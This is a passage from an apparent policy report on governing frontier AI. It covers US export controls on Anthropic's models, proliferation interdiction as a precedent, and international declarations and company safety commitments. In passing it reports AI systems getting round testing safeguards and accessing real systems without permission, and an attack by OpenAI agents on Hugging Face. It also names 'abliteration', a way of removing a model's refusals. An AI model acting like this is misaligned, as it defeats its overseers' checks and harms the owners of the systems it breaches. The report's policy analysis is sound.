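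Neither fits easily. In an analysis published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using that power against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The department could reply that a Chinese agency might easily pose as a customer in Canada. But the agency could also pose as an American customer, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

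In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice procedure that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review took place and said that "is informed" letters did not need one. His answer addresses the type of letter but does not explain why the department could skip the procedure when it was also relying on the emerging-technology power.

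The larger difficulty is the meaning of "export". Under US rules, a company can export technology without sending it abroad, because releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This part of the order had a strong legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers who worked directly with the weights, since anyone with access to the weights probably has the technology itself.

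Ordinary users send a prompt and receive a reply, but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied heavily on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote. American courts generally expect an agency that changes its position to acknowledge the change and give reasons, but Lutnick gave no reasons.

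Commerce's best reply is that a user can get something close to the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories have copied capabilities from its models this way. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can barely read, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

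The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far easier than reconstructing source code. Distillation still takes a very large number of questions. Limiting suspicious bulk use, or banning known rival laboratories, would address the risk of distillation without cutting off a foreign lawyer who asks for help with a contract.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating a model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. If a model gave a user abroad the specific information needed to make a listed machine, its reply would resemble an engineer's email with the same information, which might well need a licence. This is the most convincing argument for treating some use of a hosted model as an export. It would not support the June order, though, because Lutnick named the two models and did not identify any controlled information in their answers. Applying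 the theory would also require Anthropic to recognise controlled information as the model produced it, in conversations on any subject.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power now. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and only one chamber has passed this bill.

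Sanctions law is another possible source of authority, and the US Treasury has already used it to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia. However, it rests on a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials". A language model's answers might qualify for that protection.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models' output was protected informational material. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The critics' reading of the rules on ordinary use is the better one, but Commerce can still try its theory again.

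### Courts, Congress and Commerce since July

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling concerned punishment for Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon's views on using AI, and did not resolve whether export controls can reach a model used over the internet.

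In Congress, members of both parties have complained about rules made by private letter. At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said that major policies increasingly arrived in letters to individual companies rather than in rules that apply equally to everyone. Later that month, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). With this power, officials would not have to describe a safety decision as an export decision. It would also match Anthropic's position that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets a fair and transparent procedure.

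The measures closest to becoming law are about chips. By late November, the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act. In early December, however, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). A revised version of one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving China remote access to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

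Commerce has also concentrated on hardware. Its interim rule of 19 November deals with Chinese companies that cannot lawfully buy the best American chips but have been renting time on them abroad. Suppose a data centre in Norway orders American chips to rent to a Chinese AI developer. The supplier now needs a licence if it knows, or has strong reason to think, that the data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold. The threshold is equivalent to 2,000 chips that each score 6,000 on the "total processing performance" scale also used in the EU's list. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

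This method has a firmer legal basis than the June order because the licence attaches to chips, which a company physically ships or transfers. It can also affect access to models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers computing used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. An overseas data centre that ran a model for Chinese companies on a large scale might therefore need a licence for its hardware. But the threshold measures computing power, not what the model can do. A small group planning a cyberattack would need far less computing power than the threshold, while a company with a legitimate need to exceed it would have to apply even if its model were harmless.

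The bureau also claims that its existing rules have banned these rental arrangements since 2023. The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Businesses that relied on a narrower reading now face the same problem cloud companies faced in June, when Commerce departed from its own advisory opinions.

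The November rule also removed the list entry for model weights and the provision covering weights made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By contrast, Mayer Brown had suggested that Commerce publish the technical features that worried it in a temporary list category, so that all developers would know where they stood. Commerce can still send another "is informed" letter, but developers have no published capability threshold to help them predict one.

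### How far one government's order reaches

Lutnick could cut off users in every country within hours because Anthropic is an American company, controlled access to both models and faced American penalties if it disobeyed. He did not need another government's consent or any customs inspections. For models that stay on a provider's computers, such an order is faster than anything a supplier group can do.

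The same letter would have been useless against a Chinese company running its own model from Beijing, or against an open-weight model that users had already downloaded. It would also have come too late if someone had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 and taken them abroad. Commerce had at least claimed authority over some foreign-made weights in the 2025 rule, but it gave up that claim in November.

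No international rule specified when Lutnick could act, what evidence he needed or whom he had to consult. Members of most supplier groups must consult before approving an export that another member has refused, but no such duty applied to Fable 5. A British or French developer with a comparable model could have offered it the next day to Anthropic customers who had lost access, without its government consulting Washington.

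Allied governments also had no formal say in who got access back. Axios reported that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, yet the organisations approved on 26 June were American. The G7 countries have held talks about trusted partners, but the US government drew up the June list alone. Foreign businesses and public agencies now have to allow for losing access to American models again at short notice. They can avoid this by switching to open-weight models, which no provider can turn off.

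## What can a coalition of willing states enforce?

A government can ask other governments to act within their jurisdictions when it has no authority there itself. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, organises such requests for ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or parts for them. It has no charter or secretariat, and it creates no new right to search. The AI coalitions of 2025 and 2026 have focused more on supplies and access than on stopping cargo, and their members have promised even less than PSI participants.

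### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea that was sailing without a flag, and found 15 Scud missiles under bags of cement. Yemen said it had bought the missiles. International law allowed the Spanish to search a ship with no apparent nationality, but the US government concluded that it had no clear authority to confiscate the missiles and let them go on to Yemen.

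Bush proposed the PSI five months later. Eleven governments agreed on its only founding text, the Statement of Interdiction Principles, in Paris in September 2003, and other states join by endorsing it. Participants undertake to stop shipments to and from states and non-state actors "of proliferation concern", share intelligence quickly and strengthen their own laws. They should also search suspect ships under their own flags, "seriously consider" letting other states do so, and inspect suspicious cargo in their ports and airports. They need to take these actions only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit", so it is hard to show that a participant has broken its word by declining a request.

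Participants have held dozens of joint exercises, starting with one that Australia led in the Coral Sea in September 2003. The exercises train naval boarding teams, as well as the customs officers and lawyers who need to know whom to call in another government. A country can also discover during an exercise that it has no legal power to hold a container that is only passing through.

The authority to stop a shipment depends on where it is.

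| Where the cargo is | Who can stop it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| In port | The port state | Its customs, export control and criminal law |
| In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The coastal state | Its own law, limited by foreign ships' right of innocent passage |
| On the high seas | The flag state (where the ship is registered), or another state with its consent | The flag state's jurisdiction over its ships |
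| On an aircraft | The state whose airspace or airport the aircraft is using | That state's sovereignty over its territory and airspace |

The high seas are the hardest place to act. A warship can board a foreign merchant ship there without consent only in a few situations, such as piracy, and carrying weapons parts is not one of them. The United States has therefore signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 states, including Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant fleet. If Liberia does not answer an American request within two hours of acknowledging it, the United States can treat the silence as consent. The PSI is not legally binding, but its fastest procedure relies on these agreements, which are treaties.

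Even a flag state's consent does not guarantee a search. In May 2011, a US destroyer caught up with the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize that American officials suspected of carrying North Korean missiles to Myanmar. Belize agreed to a boarding, but the ship's North Korean master refused, and the Navy did not force its way aboard. The *Light* eventually returned home with its cargo unexamined.

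More than 100 states have endorsed the PSI, including Russia, which joined in 2004. China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa have not. China kept interdiction out of Resolution 1540 and has questioned the legality of PSI interdictions. Indonesia's absence matters because some of the world's busiest shipping lanes run through or beside its waters.

### The *BBC China*

The best-known success officials have claimed for the PSI came a month after the Paris meeting. A. Q. Khan's network had shipped centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai, where workers loaded them onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship registered in Antigua and Barbuda. American and British intelligence had been following the network. In early October 2003, after the ship passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, German officials asked the owner to divert it, and the owner sent it to Taranto, Italy.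 Officials there removed several containers holding thousands of parts. The owner could already choose where to send its ship, and Italy could already inspect cargo in its own port.

Condoleezza Rice and other senior US officials presented the seizure as a success for the PSI. But Wade Boese reported in *Arms Control Today* in 2005 that John Wolf, who had been the State Department's senior non-proliferation official at the time, called it a separate operation. Wolf's account is more convincing because the intelligence work predated the PSI, and Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States were close allies that could have cooperated without it. At most, the case shows that the method works when the intelligence is good and the owner and port state are friendly. Even then, the seizure missed another container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya. Libya reported it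 in March 2004.

The seizure's effect on Libya is also uncertain. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes that December, but his government had opened talks with Britain and the United States in March, months before the seizure. Robert Joseph, a White House official involved in the talks, thought the seizure was important because Libya could no longer deny what it was buying. Flynt Leverett, Joseph's former colleague, put more weight on the prospect of ending sanctions. Both may have contributed.

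There is little public evidence about later operations. Rice said in May 2005 that PSI partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but she gave almost no details, since disclosure could expose informants or embarrass a government that had helped quietly. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that American agencies lacked indicators for measuring the results of their PSI work. Counting seizures would not measure the PSI's effect either, because states also make them outside the initiative. In December 2009, Thailand seized about 35 tonnes of North Korean arms from a cargo aircraft in Bangkok, almost three years before it endorsed the PSI.

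### What interdiction could stop in AI

Governments can stop chips and servers much as Italy stopped the centrifuge parts. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use certain servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister said they might contain Nvidia's AI chips. Singapore used its own criminal law, as a port state in the PSI would, but the servers had already left.

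Illicit shipments of AI servers are harder to identify than the centrifuge parts sent to Libya in 2003. Those parts were suspicious in themselves, whereas companies lawfully ship AI servers all over the world, so customs officers need intelligence about the buyer. Governments also have to agree that the cargo is forbidden. According to The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, reversing Biden's policy, in the same week that his officials launched a coalition to secure AI supply chains. Partner governments have little reason to anger China by seizing a shipment for the United States if the United States might license the next one.

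Seizures would also do more to delay a large data centre than to stop a small group, which might need only one or a few servers to run a copy of a model.

Someone who has stolen model weights can send them abroad over an encrypted connection instead of shipping them through a port, and the countries along the route would see only ordinary-looking traffic. Unlike seizing centrifuges, which deprives the buyer of them, seizing a hard drive would achieve little if the thief had kept a copy. A government can still order a data centre on its territory to remove a stolen model, but it first has to learn that the model is there.

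Only a model's provider, the provider's home government or the state hosting the computers can reliably cut off a user's remote access. These governments are therefore in roughly the position of a flag state. Other states can ask them to act but cannot cut off the user themselves.

Governments could speed up such requests with agreements modeled on the ship-boarding ones. Two states could agree that if one sent evidence that a particular account was being used to prepare an attack, the other would, within two hours, either object or have the provider suspend the account. They would need officials on call at all hours, a standard of evidence and a way for a wrongly suspended customer to appeal. This could work between Britain and the United States, but it would need China's consent to cover a model running there.

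### The G7 talks at Evian

When the G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, the allies wanted access to a restricted technology. Before the American order of 12 June, Anthropic had let about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical systems such as power and water, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, and all the organisations lost access to the model at once.

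British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked the United States to exempt British citizens and companies from its ban. The United States refused, and an unnamed official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026). Other delegations tried a collective approach. At the opening dinner, several discussed with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". A diplomat said these could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

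French President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy US AI if it could be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported. He expected progress on wider access within weeks, but the leaders left without agreeing on a scheme. In their joint statement, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, they promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

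The United States then settled the matter alone, first approving only American "trusted partners" and later lifting the controls for everyone. The allies regained access but got no right to keep it. Anthropic also agreed to tell the US government about any malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Lutnick announced no similar arrangement for allied governments, whose power grids and hospitals may depend on the same models.

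A formal scheme might not have given the allies much more security. Clubic pointed out that Washington would still have defined who counted as a trusted partner and could have withdrawn that status on its own. Government selection of users was unpopular even within the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

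### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition to secure the supplies AI depends on, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of late June 2026, including Britain, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it issued a joint statement on it with the United States in January, as Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes.

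Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the Pax Silica coalition, wanted a more agile forum than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). He has also said governments should approach AI mainly "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. That makes the coalition an unlikely starting point for controls on dangerous capabilities, although it includes many of the states that would have to apply them.

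The members' promises in the *Pax Silica Declaration* are loose, with no control list, deadline or penalty. Members "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government decides its own policies. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they encourage partnership in areas that include frontier models.

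A tougher version appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, from December 2025. It refers to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to building "only" trusted networks. The version on a Lithuanian government website has neither phrase. It is unclear which governments signed which version, but ten members used the milder wording when they restated the enforcement pledge in November 2026.

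Members lost access in June despite the promise of it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel had all signed the declaration, yet their citizens lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 along with everyone else. The European Commission's representative signed for the EU on 23 June, while the US government still barred Europeans from both models.

The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of a nine-government accord, but the State Department's announcement lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to the Pax Silica coalition, they signed at its Founders Retreat, and their text cites the earlier declaration. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply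 chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), adds a shared definition of the "sensitive technologies" that need protecting. These include goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Model weights could fit this description, but the signatories did not name any models or agree to license their export. Unlike members of the supplier groups, they also did not promise to tell one another about refused sales. They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience.

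The signatories only affirm that protecting the technology is "a shared endeavor", though some press accounts made the declaration sound stronger. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), for instance, reported that they would work together to stop theft and smuggling. The enforceable measure that week was the US Commerce Department's own rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*), so members are facing some diplomatic opposition over a text that requires almost nothing of them.

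Pax Silica's planned "Pax Pass" project would give approved partners faster processing when they ship valuable AI goods through Panama, with cargo verification and a risk assessment. Helberg presented it as a way to "reduce friction" in trade. If customs agencies shared the results of those checks, they could also use them to spot suspicious shipments, but nobody has announced that they will.

### Denying outsiders and rationing among friends

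The PSI and the supplier groups try to deny goods to outsiders. Members stay because they share a fear of the buyer and because cooperation usually requires little sacrifice. They can still be tempted to make the sale anyway, or to let a suspicious ship pass to avoid a quarrel. The PSI requires much less of its members than COCOM did during the Cold War, which helps explain why it attracted more than 100 states.

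A trusted-partner scheme would ration access among partners, who would join because they needed what the supplier had. The supplier could enforce its terms in a way the PSI cannot, by suspending a partner that shared its account or failed to protect a model. But the partners would have no similar leverage over the supplier. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, told the Evian summit that the main issue for countries outside the United States was control over their own AI supply chain. The events of the previous week supported his view, though his company would benefit from it.

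Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that only states whose rules for frontier AI meet an international agency's standards should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He argues that suppliers could enforce this condition because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Member states would have a continuing reason to accept inspections because they would need new chips every few years.

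Pax Silica already includes several states that such a plan would need, including the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. In principle, the Dutch could also make their exports conditional on reliable access to American models. But they would risk a major industry and a dispute with their most powerful ally, and neither declaration commits the other members to support them.

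## What have states and companies promised about frontier AI?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made political commitments on frontier models, mostly about how developers test and secure them. National leaders asked for mandatory testing in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains promises from both governments and companies. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their earlier promises. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the most demanding, its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

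### From Hiroshima to Seoul

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting their limitations publicly and protecting model weights against theft.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare them. The OECD does not audit the answers. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) analysed the first 20 sets, including those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

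At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

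A company that kept this promise might have to give up a valuable product, which the Hiroshima code does not require. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can set them high enough that it never has to stop.

Governments made separate promises at Seoul. According to a UK government press release, leaders signed a declaration on cooperation and agreed that their AI safety institutes would form a network to share information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes would also monitor safety incidents.

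The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a broader text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed it, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Organisers would have struggled to satisfy both, because adding the international rules Britain found missing would have made the text more multilateral.

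### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the Call at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI. They referred to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. The official text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

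- companies "to develop transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks;
- governments and regional organisations "to further develop and coordinate common standards" and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

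The leaders "call for" these steps but do not commit to carrying them out. They ask companies for mandatory testing, but no companies signed, and the text does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. Germany or Canada could require tests by law for models sold in its own market, but neither promised to. The Call itself is not binding, although The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", which fairly describes mandatory testing. The Call also does not create a UN agency or specify the thresholds that would trigger intervention (Hindustan Times, 2026).

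The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in the Call. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency was created by a treaty, its statute, and inspects nuclear sites under legal agreements with states. A comparable institution for AI would probably need a similar legal basis, so the non-binding Call proposes a body that may require a binding text. The word "explore" allowed leaders to support the idea without deciding whether it does.

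The signatories are 20 countries and the European Commission, though press counts differ. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The official launch list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries plus the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* has the correct total.

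The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. President Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Without the United States and China, the signatories have no direct authority over most of the leading developers. They have some influence through their markets, particularly the EU, which already regulates general-purpose models sold in its market.

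The Call may have attracted a wide range of countries partly because the leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa could support these aims despite having no frontier developer to regulate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

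### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together around 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to follow up on the G7 discussions at Evian in June. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the presidency said it was the first declaration to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That claim understates the Seoul commitments, although governments and companies did not sign those jointly.

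The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) mixes fairly specific promises with expressions of support, and its verbs help to tell them apart.

| Subject | Who | Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | "commit to implement" | Mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
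| Disclosure | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Information on capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Secure, confidential channels for raising concerns |
| Safety standards | All | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Following standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Evaluation results | All | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
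| Evaluation methods | All | "are committed to establishing" | Work towards a common framework, with no deadline |
| Independent assessment | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Some access for outside evaluators, largely at the developer's discretion |
| Incident reporting | All | "recognize the value of strengthening" | Nothing specific |
| Liability for large-scale harm | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Nothing specific |
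| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Nothing specific |

The promise on shutdown is the clearest. It covers training and internal use, so it would apply to incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. But the signatories set no threshold at which a developer must stop a model, whereas the Seoul companies had at least promised to write their own thresholds. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that someone has stolen or downloaded.

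The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is weaker than it sounds because it depends on a national authority having set or recognised a standard. A company would have nothing to comply with in a country without such rules, and would mostly be promising to obey the law in a country with detailed ones.

The promise to support independent assessment has the most caveats. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could refuse an evaluator access and still argue that it had kept its word. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by separately promising to host independent evaluators inside their companies.

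On incident reporting, the signatories say they are committed to early warning systems, but their more detailed wording is tentative. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". ABC Color's summary of the French communiqué says policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale harm, but in the declaration they only recognise the need to do so.

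Developers evidently found open-weight models a difficult subject. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, but do not say how to do that while addressing the danger. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, both signatories, depend on open models for part of their business.

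Official lists differ on which governments signed. The Dutch government names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office names six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report. Stanciuc (2026) also counts six in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

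The Dutch list may have recorded attendance rather than signatures. All three disputed states took part in the meeting, and the list matches the heads of state and government that ABC Color says attended, plus the French host. The shorter list is safer to use until those three governments confirm that they signed.

Both official lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list.

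Of the 20 countries behind the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on the Dutch or Canadian list for Paris. The other 15 did not necessarily refuse to sign. The French presidency did not name Germany or Singapore, for example, among the governments taking part, and the declaration remains open to new signatories.

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked effective enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits. The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to advance international standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, which would give governments another chance to add the missing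 details.

The United States has its own voluntary text. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta and xAI made promises to their own government, whose goodwill matters more to their business, but have not joined the international text.

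### Have companies kept their promises?

The voluntary commitments that have been scored in the most detail are those that companies made to the Biden White House. Seven developers made eight commitments in July 2023, including to test their models, share information about risks and protect model weights. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

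The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could only score public information, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. Outsiders therefore had little means of knowing how well the weights were protected, and the low scores are not proof that protection was poor.

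The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether companies published the frameworks they promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies, out of 20 signatories. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

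The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so these low scores do not prove that companies broke their promises. The researchers work with SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management and supported the Paris Declaration. But they also found that almost none of the frameworks specified the capability level at which the company would pause development, which bears directly on what companies promised at Seoul.

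Nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has broken a promise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing detailed safety information alongside it. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for a model's safety report, so each side could defend its reading.

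Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

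A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if the most careful developer stops while its rivals continue. However, the pledge no longer applies when rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most likely to face pressure to cut corners. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Anthropic made the change openly, so its critics could at least see what it had given up.

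### Do voluntary promises lead to binding rules?

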